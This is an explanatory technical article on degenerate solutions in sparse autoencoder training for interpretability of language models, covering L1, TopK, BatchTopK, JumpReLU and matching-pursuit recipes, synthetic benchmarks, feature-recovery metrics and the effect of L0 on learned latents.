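# Degenerate solutions in sparse autoencoder training: how they arise and how to detect them

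## Sparse autoencoders and what makes a solution degenerate

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what trained networks compute internally, use SAEs to find out which concepts a language model represents at a given moment. They hope that each direction will stand for one concept, such as "country" or "noun", but training only adjusts the weights so that the sum comes close to the original state and uses few directions. Some settings of the weights, called degenerate solutions, meet both goals even though their directions correspond to no concept.

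### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every layer, computes a list of numbers for each token. This list, called the activation, is a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each activation has 4,096 dimensions.

Interpreting a network one neuron at a time works badly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of input. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

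A direction in the activation space may be a better unit than a neuron. Suppose the model represents a concept by adding a vector in a particular direction to the activation, and the vector is longer when the concept is more strongly present. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of vectors for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A feature is a concept the model represents as a direction in this way. The assumption that models work like this is called the linear representation hypothesis. It has exceptions, since some concepts seem to lie on circles.

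A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents far more than 4,096 concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) cited superposition as one hypothesised cause of polysemantic neurons. This overlap causes interference, meaning that a reading along one feature's direction also picks up part of every feature that overlaps with it.

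Storing several features in one dimension causes few errors when the features are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features that share a single dimension. One adds +1 to the activation and the other adds −1, so a positive number means that the first feature is on and a negative number means that the second is. This fails only when both are on, because they cancel to 0, which is also the value when neither is on. If each is independently on for one input in a hundred, both are on for one in ten thousand. The readout has to be nonlinear, because the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

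If the features were separated, a researcher could see which concepts the model represents on any input, trace how one leads to another, or change one and observe the effect on the output. Older decompositions such as principal component analysis yield at most n components for n-dimensional activations, too few to give each feature its own. A sparse autoencoder can have many times more than n directions.

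### The autoencoder and its loss

Write x for an activation. The encoder turns it into M numbers, one for each hidden unit of the autoencoder, and the decoder turns those numbers back into an approximation x̂:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The hidden units are called latents, and M is the width of the autoencoder. Each latent has a row of the matrix E, its encoder direction, and an entry in the bias b, which together determine how strongly it responds to x. The function σ sets most of the responses to zero, and a latent fires on an input when its resulting value zᵢ is above zero. Each latent also has a column dᵢ of the matrix D, its decoder direction. The decoder multiplies each dᵢ by zᵢ, sums the results and adds a constant vector c. The decoder directions together form the dictionary. Many papers use "feature" for latents as well as for the model's concepts, which obscures the question of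 whether a given latent matches one of those concepts.

Training needs no labels. It adjusts E, D, b and c by gradient descent to lower a loss, averaged over many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. Its average is the mean squared error (MSE). S measures how far the latents are from sparse, and the coefficient λ sets the weight of this term. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents that fire on one input.

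Reconstruction error alone can't show whether an autoencoder has learned useful features. An autoencoder with 2n latents can reconstruct every activation exactly by giving each of the n coordinates of x one latent for its positive part and one for its negative part, but its latents then represent only the original neurons. The sparsity requirement is meant to rule out this solution, and researchers have enforced it in four main ways.

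**L1.** The natural choice for S is the number of latents that fire, but gradient descent cannot use that count directly. A small change to a weight almost never alters the count, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used the L1 norm, which for non-negative latents is the sum of their values, and set σ to the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. L1 supplies a gradient, but it penalises the size of the values as well as the number of latents that fire. If one latent with a decoder direction of length 1 has to reconstruct a feature of strength m, the loss (m − z)² + λz is lowest at z = m − λ/2, so the latent always underestimates the feature's strength. This bias, known as shrinkage, motivated much of the later work.

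*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) replaced the sparsity penalty with a TopK activation σ, which keeps the k largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero. L0 then equals k by construction, and the loss is just the reconstruction error plus a small auxiliary term. Every input gets the same k, however much information it contains.

**BatchTopK.** Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, select the largest latent values across a whole training batch instead of for each input separately. In a batch of B inputs, the method keeps the B×k largest values, so one input can use more than k latents and another fewer, while the average stays at k. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so that the result for one input no longer depends on the other inputs in its batch. The threshold is the smallest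 value kept in a batch, averaged over several batches.

**JumpReLU.** *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced a learned threshold for each latent. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, which avoids shrinkage, and values below it become zero. S is the actual number of latents that fire, which gives no useful gradient on a single input. The loss on one input jumps when a threshold crosses that input's value, but the average loss over all inputs changes smoothly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope of this average loss from inputs whose values fall within a narrow window around the threshold.

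The person training the autoencoder sets L0 directly with TopK and BatchTopK. With L1 and JumpReLU, they set λ and see the resulting L0 only afterwards, so reaching a particular L0 can take several runs. The L1 recipe is now mainly of historical interest, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art.

### Scoring a trained autoencoder

A raw reconstruction error means little by itself because activations differ in scale from model to model. Gao and colleagues divide it by the error from always predicting the mean activation. Explained variance is one minus that ratio, so a normalised error of 0.2 corresponds to 80 percent explained variance.

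Some latents, called dead latents, stop firing during training and never start again. Identifying them in practice requires a cut-off, and Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. A dead latent takes up width and contributes nothing. It is also hard to revive because it gets no gradient from the reconstruction error while it is not firing. The auxiliary term in TopK and BatchTopK training addresses this by training dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones.

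Precision and recall describe how well a latent detects a concept. Suppose a text contains 100 tokens that start with C, and a latent fires on 50 tokens, 40 of which start with C. Its precision is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent, and its recall is 40 out of 100, or 40 percent. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, here about 53 percent. Gao and colleagues also use precision and recall to judge how well a description fits a latent. A description that is too broad has good recall, because it covers most of the latent's firings, but poor precision, because it also covers many tokens on which the latent does not fire.

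Sparse probing is a related test. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal values to predict a label, such as whether a passage is in French. A sparse probe uses only one or a few latents, and researchers usually compare it with a linear probe trained on the full activation. If the autoencoder has given the concept its own latent, the sparse probe should perform nearly as well. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, trained a one-latent probe on every latent for each task, and kept the best probe. The method's main weakness, which they also point out, is that whoever picks the tasks must assume in advance which concepts the model has.

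### The simplest degenerate solution

A degenerate solution is a setting of the weights whose latents do not match the correct features, but which does at least as well on the training objective as a solution whose latents do. Explained variance and L0 cannot detect it because they measure reconstruction and sparsity, which training already optimises.

The simplest case arises because the L1 penalty depends on the size of a latent's output but not on the length of its decoder direction. A latent that outputs 4 on some input and has a decoder direction of length 1 adds a vector of length 4 to the reconstruction and 4 to the penalty. If its encoder direction and bias are halved and its decoder direction is doubled, the latent outputs 2 along a direction of length 2, which adds the same vector. The reconstruction is unchanged and the same latents fire, but the penalty falls from 4 to 2. As Rajamanoharan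 and colleagues point out, repeating this rescaling can bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero.

Rescaling by itself doesn't change the dictionary's directions, but it lets any set of latents have a sparsity penalty close to zero. A dictionary with hundreds of latents firing on each input is then penalized no more than the correct one, so only the reconstruction error guides training.

Bricken and colleagues closed the loophole by holding every decoder direction at length 1. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) set out an alternative, which leaves the lengths free and multiplies each latent's value in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction:

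S(z) = Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

When the penalty multiplies each latent's output by the length of its decoder direction, halving the output and doubling the length leaves the penalty unchanged, so rescaling does not lower it. After training, dividing each decoder direction by its length and multiplying the latent's encoder weights and bias by that length gives an equivalent autoencoder with directions of length 1. Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that weighting the penalty this way and fixing the directions at length 1 have the same optima up to scaling. The choice between them can make training easier or harder, but it does not change which dictionary is best. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU with a penalty on the number of active latents do not have the rescaling problem, because none of them penalises the size of a latent's output.

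Other degenerate solutions remain possible after these repairs. Gao and colleagues describe an infinitely wide autoencoder in which a single latent fires on each input. Because it has a latent for every possible direction, it reconstructs perfectly at the lowest possible L0, but its dictionary has no structure. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified loss that has no sparsity penalty and treats features as if they occurred one at a time. When there are more latents than features, many settings of the weights tie at zero loss, and some of them recover no feature.

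### A wrong optimum or a failed search

Leaving ties aside, an autoencoder can end up with wrong latents for two reasons. One is a wrong optimum, where the wrong latents have a lower loss than the correct ones. The other is a failed search, where the correct latents would have the lower loss but training didn't find them. More training, a better optimiser or a new starting point may fix a failed search. With a wrong optimum, these bring the autoencoder closer to the wrong latents, so the remedy has to change the loss, the width or the L0.

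The L1 objective can have a wrong optimum even with an ideal encoder, one that finds the best latent values for every input. Dorrell shows that at an optimum, no latent fires only on inputs where another latent also fires. But many concepts are related this way. For example, every border collie is a dog, so a dictionary with one correct latent for "dog" and one for "border collie" cannot be optimal.

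Two of the best-known failures of sparse autoencoders are usually explained as wrong optima. In feature hedging, one latent mixes parts of correlated features when the autoencoder has too few latents or too few of them fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to the squared reconstruction error. In feature absorption, a general latent stops firing on some of its cases because a more specific latent has taken over its direction there. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to the pressure for sparsity, as do Shi and colleagues. Dense latents, which fire on a large share of inputs (usually more than 10 percent), are harder to classify. A latent may fire that often because of a fault in training or because the model really does represent something on most tokens.

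*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the correct features are optimal when there are at least as many latents as features, no two feature directions point even partly the same way, and features are so rare that more than one is almost never present at once. Ordinary text is far from meeting the last condition, as the four features of "Canada" suggest. Even when the correct latents have the lowest possible loss, training can fail to find them.

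Tang and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. There are two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which occur one at a time, and two latents, and only the latent with the larger value may fire. The correct solution gives each feature its own latent and has a loss of 0. Suppose that latent 1 has the encoder direction (1, 1) and the decoder direction (½, ½), while all of latent 2's weights are zero. Latent 1 then outputs 1 for either feature, so the reconstruction is always (½, ½). Each feature contributes an error of ½, for a total loss of 1. No small change to latent 1's weights reduces the loss, because (½, ½) is the best single reconstruction for the two inputs. Latent 2 receives no gradient because it never fires. If training reaches this point, it stays there, with one polysemantic latent and one dead one. Tang and colleagues prove that such points are common under their simplified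 loss. They recommend resampling, which restarts dead latents in directions that the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

With synthetic data, one can check directly which of the two has happened. Because the experimenter chose the features, they can build a ground-truth autoencoder from them by hand and compare its loss with that of the trained one. If the ground-truth autoencoder has the higher loss, a better optimizer would not have found it. One can also start training from the ground-truth weights, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do in one experiment, to rule out a bad starting point as the cause of a bad result.

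Theory is a weaker guide, because a simplified problem may have a different optimum from the real one. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) compares trained autoencoders with a proven optimum for two features and an ideal encoder. Plascencia does not treat a mismatch as proof that training missed a better solution, since the optimum may be different with an ordinary encoder and hundreds of features. Language models are even harder to judge, because nobody has a list of their features and so there is no ground-truth autoencoder to compare with.

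## Testing a training recipe on data with known features

Only synthetic data allows a direct comparison between latents and the true features. Anyone choosing a training recipe can therefore test it on synthetic data first and check whether an autoencoder that reconstructs well has also learned the correct latents.

Most synthetic tests have been small, many with fewer than ten independent features, and each paper uses its own set-up, which makes the results hard to compare. Benchmark scores on real language models vary so much between training runs that small differences between recipes are hard to detect. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) offer a large, standard synthetic data set. Every concept in it is a direction, as sparse autoencoders assume, so a recipe that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model. They therefore treat it as a lower-bound test.

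### Building a synthetic activation

The benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature starts as a random vector of length 1, and an optimiser then adjusts the vectors' directions to reduce their overlap. The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, would overlap about as much.

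The program produces each activation in four steps:

1. It decides which features fire. The most common feature has a 40 percent chance and the rarest a 0.05 percent chance, with a power law in between, much like word frequencies. To make some features tend to fire together, the program draws one normally distributed number per feature, with correlations among the numbers. A feature fires if its number exceeds the threshold that gives it the right probability.
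2. It applies a hierarchy. There are 128 trees, which contain 10,880 of the features, and each feature above the lowest level has four children. A child can fire only when its parent does, and only one of the four siblings can fire at a time, just as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both.
3. It draws a strength for each feature that fires, on average between 4 and 5. A child's strength also scales with its parent's.
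4. It multiplies each direction by its strength, adds up the results and adds a constant vector.

On average 34 features fire, so the true L0 is 34.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training autoencoders with 4,096 latents on this data, a quarter of the number of features. They chose this mismatch because language models presumably have more features than any autoencoder has latents. The narrow width makes the test harder by encouraging feature hedging, which they regard as a problem to solve rather than an unfair handicap. One run uses 200 million activations and takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100 graphics processor, so repeating it with several random starting points is practical.

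### Scoring the latents against the features

The feature-recovery score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Despite its name, it compares directions. One computes the cosine between every decoder direction dⱼ and every feature direction fᵢ, ignoring the sign, and finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. The score is the average over the matched pairs:

MCC = (1 / min(M, N)) · Σ |cos(dⱼ, fᵢ)|

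Here M is the number of latents and N the number of features. Because the pairing is one-to-one, if ten latents all copy the same common feature, only one of them can be matched to it. A perfect dictionary scores 1, but a useless one still scores above 0, because with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, even a random direction has a cosine of about 0.15 with its closest feature.

Uniqueness measures duplication directly. Each latent is paired with its best-matching feature, this time without the one-to-one rule, so several latents can share a feature. Uniqueness is the number of different features in these pairs divided by the number of latents. If 4,096 latents have 3,072 different best matches, uniqueness is 0.75.

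MCC and uniqueness are computed only from decoder directions. To test when latents fire, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature and compute precision, recall and F1, then average each score over all latents. When they made feature strengths vary more, MCC rose and F1 fell for every recipe. Occasional very strong firings make a feature's direction easier to learn, but very weak firings are hard to tell from interference.

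### The best reconstructions came from poor latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of autoencoder at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random starting points each. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train each nested part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation by itself, had the highest MCC and F1 but explained comparatively little variance. Someone who chose a recipe by explained variance would have rejected the one with the best latents. BatchTopK and JumpReLU had similar scores on all three measures.

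Even the Matryoshka autoencoders' F1 peaked at about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained supervised linear probes on the same activations for the 4,096 most frequent features, and these reached 0.974. The probes had the advantage of learning from labels, and each had its own tuned threshold. But a linear probe has the same form as the encoder of one JumpReLU latent, since both read the activation along one direction and compare the result with a threshold. An encoder of this form could therefore detect the features much better than the trained ones did, so the encoder's simplicity doesn't explain the gap. The more likely cause is the training objective or the optimization.

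Matching-pursuit autoencoders had the opposite profile, with the highest explained variance of all and poor MCC and F1. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced this design, which has no separate encoder. The autoencoder picks the latent whose decoder direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder until it has picked k latents, whereas a TopK autoencoder picks all k at once. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that each pick in matching pursuit accounts for what the earlier ones have already covered, so the reconstruction improves step by step.

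Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536 to see how overlap between features affects each design. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap and interfere more, which should make reconstruction harder. As overlap grew, explained variance fell for four of the five designs, but for matching pursuit it rose while MCC and F1 fell.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) and two latents have decoder directions 30 degrees to either side of it, (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). An encoder that projects the activation onto both decoder directions at once outputs 0.87 for each latent. Their contributions add up to (1.5, 0), for a squared error of 0.25. Matching pursuit gives the first latent 0.87, finds a remainder of (0.25, −0.43), and gives the second latent only 0.43. This lowers the squared error to about 0.06, and neither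 direction had to be a feature. An ordinary encoder could also learn weights that cancel the overlap between two latents, but no single matrix can cancel all the overlap among 4,096 latents in 768 dimensions.

Using overlapping latents together therefore adds error in an ordinary encoder, whereas matching pursuit can correct for the overlap on each input and use almost any well-spread set of directions. Matching pursuit also benefits from low dimension. The average squared cosine between two random directions is one divided by the number of dimensions, so the best of 4,096 random latents removes about three times the share of error in 256 dimensions as in 768. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe this as overfitting to superposition noise and suggest that it may explain why simple encoders have been so hard to outperform.

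More flexible encoders do not always fail, though. In a small synthetic hierarchy, *From Flat to Hierarchical* found that matching pursuit was the only design tested that recovered the structure both within and between levels, although it too degraded when interference was high. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with an optimisation that searches for the best sparse latent values for each activation. The method then removes the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes, and during training it penalises latents that fire together and point in similar directions. It recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings.

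Features fire independently in those 16 settings, without the hierarchy or correlation found in SynthSAEBench, so it is unclear how well the method would do on that benchmark. It also takes more compute to train, and Choi and colleagues tried it only on small models. *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun et al., 2026) proposes a compromise that groups related latents to reduce the compute needed to optimise for each input. Better reconstruction from a new encoder is not evidence of better latents until someone has also measured its MCC and F1.

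### Near-perfect reconstruction with almost no features

In September 2026 Plascencia reported a more extreme case. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, and each feature normally fired on one input in 32, with a strength between 1 and 2. Some features formed nested pairs of a parent and a child, in which the child never fired without its parent. Plascencia trained a plain L1 autoencoder, with decoder directions of length 1, from 20 random starting points in each of ten settings. The settings varied the penalty λ, the share of nested pairs and, in one case, the width.

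Two outcomes seemed likely beforehand: training could recover the features or merge them. Plascencia defines recovery as a one-to-one match between features and latents, with every cosine similarity at least 0.95. In a merge, one latent's direction is a mixture of two features' directions. For two nested features and an ideal encoder, the proven optimum has one latent for the parent and another for the parent and child together.

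None of the 200 runs recovered all the features, and none produced a merged latent. The reconstruction error was at most about 0.1 percent of the activations' average squared length, but only 215 of the 51,200 possible feature matches (0.4 percent) reached a cosine of 0.95. In a typical run, the median feature's best-matching latent had a cosine between 0.47 and 0.73, compared with about 0.35 for random directions. The latents also fired 10 to 28 times as often as the features. With no nested pairs, for example, an average input activated about 8 features but about 123 of the 256 latents. Plascencia calls this a diffuse phase.

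In the setting with the best-aligned latents, doubling the number of updates raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia's main runs computed each update from the whole training set, which is unusual, so Plascencia also tried ordinary small batches. Those runs reached the same plateau about 64 times faster. Plascencia then used small batches for all 165 combinations of penalty, nesting and width in the original plan. None of these 3,300 runs recovered all 256 features or merged any, although a third of them could not have recovered all 256 because they had only 128 latents.

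Smaller studies, by contrast, usually find that most latents match features and that hierarchy then causes specific errors such as absorption. Absorption requires a general latent, and Plascencia's autoencoders had almost none. Plascencia suggests several reasons for the difference. The data has four features per dimension, and about eight fire at once, which is more crowded than in many toy studies. The plain L1 recipe doesn't revive dead latents, and the thresholds for recovery and merging are strict. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of nesting, because a nested child fires on only one input in 1,024 instead of one in 32.

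A rough calculation suggests that the correct features do not have the lowest loss in this experiment. With eight features active in 64 dimensions, a reading along one feature's direction includes interference of about 0.5 from the others, a third of the feature's own average strength. Over eight features, errors of that size add about 1.2 to Plascencia's loss, which counts half the squared error. The featureless autoencoder with two latents per coordinate needs only 128 latents here and has no reconstruction error. Its sparsity penalty is about 0.3 at the largest λ Plascencia tried.

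Measurements by Choi and colleagues support this explanation. They also used four features per dimension, and their L1 autoencoder learned an almost correct dictionary, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. But with its own encoder, it explained only 66 percent of the variance. When they kept the dictionary and searched for the best latent values on each input, the explained variance rose to 89 percent. A correct dictionary with an ordinary encoder can therefore reconstruct much worse than a diffuse one. If the correct features do have the higher loss, the diffuse solutions are a wrong optimum, which would explain why longer training did not help.

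The autoencoder of Choi and colleagues had an L0 of 67, close to the true value of 60. None of Plascencia's settings produced an L0 near the true value, so a recipe that sets L0 directly might behave differently on the same data, though it might also fail. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested newer recipes on 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, whereas TopK recovered nearly all of them in one setting.

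### Theorems and their assumptions

The ties at zero loss that Tang and colleagues describe follow from the form of their simplified loss:

L̃ = Σ M_d ‖f_d − Dσ(E f_d)‖²

The sum runs over the features, f_d is the direction of feature d, and the weight M_d depends on how often and how strongly that feature fires alone. The loss is zero exactly when the autoencoder reproduces every f_d, which does not require any single latent to point along f_d.

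Three ReLU latents can perfectly reconstruct the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) without learning either one. Latent 1 has the encoder direction (1, 1) and the decoder direction (½, ½). Latent 2 has (1, −1) and (½, −½), and latent 3 has (−1, 1) and (−½, ½). On the feature (1, 0), latents 1 and 2 each output 1, and their decoder directions add up to (1, 0). On (0, 1), latents 1 and 3 each output 1, and their decoder directions add up to (0, 1). Reconstruction is also perfect when both features are on, but every decoder direction is 45 degrees away from the nearest feature. When only one feature is on, the correct solution fires one latent and this one fires two, so a sparsity requirement would separate them. A real training objective therefore leaves fewer ties than the theorem implies.

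The theorem of Tang and colleagues on bad stopping points applies to any division of the features among the latents in which at least one latent responds to several features, provided that some encoder can produce this pattern. For each such pattern, there are weights that produce it and have a loss above zero that cannot be reduced by changing only the decoder, or only the encoder within that pattern. Changing both together might still reduce the loss, so the theorem does not establish that gradient descent gets stuck at every such point.

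There is some evidence that training gets stuck in practice. On Llama 3.1 8B, Tang and colleagues compared training with and without resampling dead latents. Resampling led to a lower final loss, so the run without it had missed a better solution. In this comparison, they measured only the loss, not whether the latents became more correct.

Their theory assumes linear, independent features with non-negative strengths, an autoencoder without biases, and an average of at most one feature firing per input. Even at an average of one, the simplified loss is not a reliable guide, because the proven bound on its inaccuracy is as large as the worst possible reconstruction error. In their synthetic benchmark, about 10 of 1,000 features fire at a time, which is well outside the theorem's range.

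On that 768-dimensional benchmark, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered about 85 percent of the features, while L1 and JumpReLU recovered none. Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, a penalty that pulls some latents towards known feature directions. Anchoring 100 latents raised BatchTopK's recovery of the remaining features from 85 to 89 percent, but did not fix the failure of L1 and JumpReLU. In real data, no feature direction is known for certain, so they use the average activation of a labelled class instead.

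An autoencoder can also have the right directions and still identify the wrong features in an input. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* derives an exact optimum when features that share dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons. It assumes that the encoder and decoder share one set of weights, with no bias or L1 penalty. Under these assumptions, the correct feature directions are optimal, but interference distorts the latents' values.

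For instance, suppose three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third largely cancel, which leaves the activation (0.5, 0.2). The latents then output 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which is the strongest, looks weaker than the first, and the third is missed. With three directions 120 degrees apart and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.3, 0 and 0, so two of the three features are missed.

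These examples reflect superposition as much as they reflect autoencoders. Strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same activation (0.5, 0.2) as the true strengths, and any method that prefers few active features would choose them. Sparsity helps only because it makes such cancellations rare. In theory, a better decoder can exploit this sparsity more fully than a linear one. Shi and colleagues cite results showing that a single linear map needs a number of dimensions nearly quadratic in the number of active features to recover every combination of them, while sparse optimisation can do so with a number that is linear up to a logarithmic factor.

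The remedy in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* is to weight the reconstruction error separately for each dimension of the activation, with less weight on dimensions that many features share. Those dimensions are unknown in a real network, so the method uses variance as a proxy and gives high-variance dimensions more weight. In synthetic data with 200 features, the weighting reduced the error in the estimated feature strengths when features fired often, while reconstruction error stayed similar. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, it raised an interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points over 12 layers. That score measures how well one language model can predict when a latent fires from a description written by another model. A latent can be easy to describe without matching a feature, so the gain is only indirect evidence of better feature recovery.

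None of these results proves that feature recovery is impossible in general. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method designed around mathematical guarantees of recovery. Any such guarantee also depends on assumptions about the data that real activations may not satisfy.

### How far a synthetic result carries over

The same recipe can succeed on one synthetic data set and fail on another. Choi and colleagues varied the number of features in 768 dimensions, keeping the true L0 at 60. When all features were equally common, the average cosine between TopK's decoder directions and the features was 0.98 with 3,072 features, 0.81 with 6,144, 0.23 with 9,216 and 0.18 with 12,288, the last barely better than random directions would achieve. Recovery also fell when some features were much more common than others. Choi and colleagues suggest that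 such differences in the data may explain why recovery succeeded in some earlier studies and not in others.

| Data | Features | Dimensions | True L0 | Features independent? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | No | Best F1 0.88 (Matryoshka) |
| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | 4 to 8 | Only without nesting | No full recovery in 200 runs (L1) |
| Tang and colleagues | 1,000 | 768 | 10 | Yes | 85% of features (TopK), none (L1) |
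| Choi and colleagues, smallest | 3,072 | 768 | 60 | Yes | Average cosine 0.98 (TopK) |
| Choi and colleagues, largest | 12,288 | 768 | 60 | Yes | Average cosine 0.18 (TopK) |

Nobody knows which of these rows is closest to a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they could not determine the right number of features, or how strongly features should correlate and overlap. Their hierarchy is a simplification, some real concepts are not single directions, and real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to simulate. Success on synthetic data is therefore weak evidence that a recipe will find a language model's features.

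Failure on synthetic data is more informative than success, but only if whatever caused the failure is no more severe there than in real activations. Plascencia's features have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.35 with their nearest neighbours, more than twice the overlap in SynthSAEBench, so failure to recover them may be weak evidence about a model with thousands of dimensions. Poor tuning can also be mistaken for a flaw in the recipe. JumpReLU recovered nothing in Tang and colleagues' benchmark, but it performed about as well as BatchTopK for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who had adjusted its starting threshold and other settings to suit synthetic data.

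Rankings of recipes seem to carry over to other data better than absolute scores do. On language models, as on synthetic data, Matryoshka autoencoders do well on tests of latent quality but reconstruct poorly, matching pursuit reconstructs well but does poorly on those tests, and supervised probes beat autoencoder latents. Within the synthetic benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found much the same ranking when they changed the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the hierarchy. The main exception was when feature strengths varied widely. The old L1 recipe then had the best MCC, and they could not explain why.

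## Choosing how many latents may fire at once

Papers on sparse autoencoders usually treat the choice of L0 as a matter of preference. They train each recipe at several L0 values, plot explained variance against L0, and judge the recipe with the higher curve to be better. Raising L0 increases explained variance but makes the description of each activation less simple, and the papers treat any reasonably low value as acceptable.

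Tests that use the latents for a task give different results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained sparse probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, using autoencoders that others had trained. Probes on autoencoders with a larger L0 did better, while width made little difference. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer the explanation that L0 affects which directions the autoencoder learns, and that it learns wrong ones when L0 is too low or too high.

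### With too few firings, latents mix correlated features

Their smallest experiment has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each fires on 40 percent of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK autoencoder with five latents and an L0 of 2 learns all five features exactly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then lowered L0 to 1.8, which BatchTopK permits because it fixes only the average number of latents that fire per input. They started this run from the correct weights, but training changed them. The latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a component of feature 0's direction, but none of one another's. When the correlation was −0.4 instead, each of the four latents gained a negative component of feature 0's direction.

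The mixing grew as the correlation got stronger, whether positive or negative, and disappeared when the correlation was zero. It also grew as L0 fell further below 2, and below about 1.7 the latents hardly resembled any feature. Letting the features overlap slightly, as they would in superposition, made the results noisier but did not change the pattern.

Negative correlations may be most harmful in a language model, because most pairs of concepts are unrelated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". A researcher who added that latent's direction to an activation to make the model write French poetry would also steer the model away from Harry Potter.

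A larger experiment used 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between the features and a true L0 of 11. The most common feature fired on 34.5 percent of inputs and the rarest on 5 percent. With 50 latents and an L0 of 11, the autoencoder again learned every feature. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for common features were the worst affected.

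Training ends up there because that solution has a lower reconstruction error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built the ground-truth autoencoder for this data and limited it to the same L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, against 2.73 for the trained one. The ground-truth autoencoder leaves out six of the eleven active features on average, and each omission adds the square of that feature's strength, about 1, to the error. A latent that mixes correlated features reduces this error, because whenever it fires it also adds a little of the features that usually accompany its own.

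The comparison slightly favours the trained autoencoder because it learns a constant vector, which the ground-truth autoencoder lacks. By a rough calculation, adding the best constant to the ground-truth autoencoder would lower its error by less than 1, which is under half of the gap.

Setting L0 too low by just one can give an incorrect autoencoder a lower error than the correct one. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes a similar test with 20 features and a true L0 of 5. At an L0 of 4, the trained autoencoder had an error of 0.42, while the correct one had an error of 0.53. In the trained autoencoder, feature 0, which was correlated with all the other features, had no latent of its own, and its direction was spread across the other latents.

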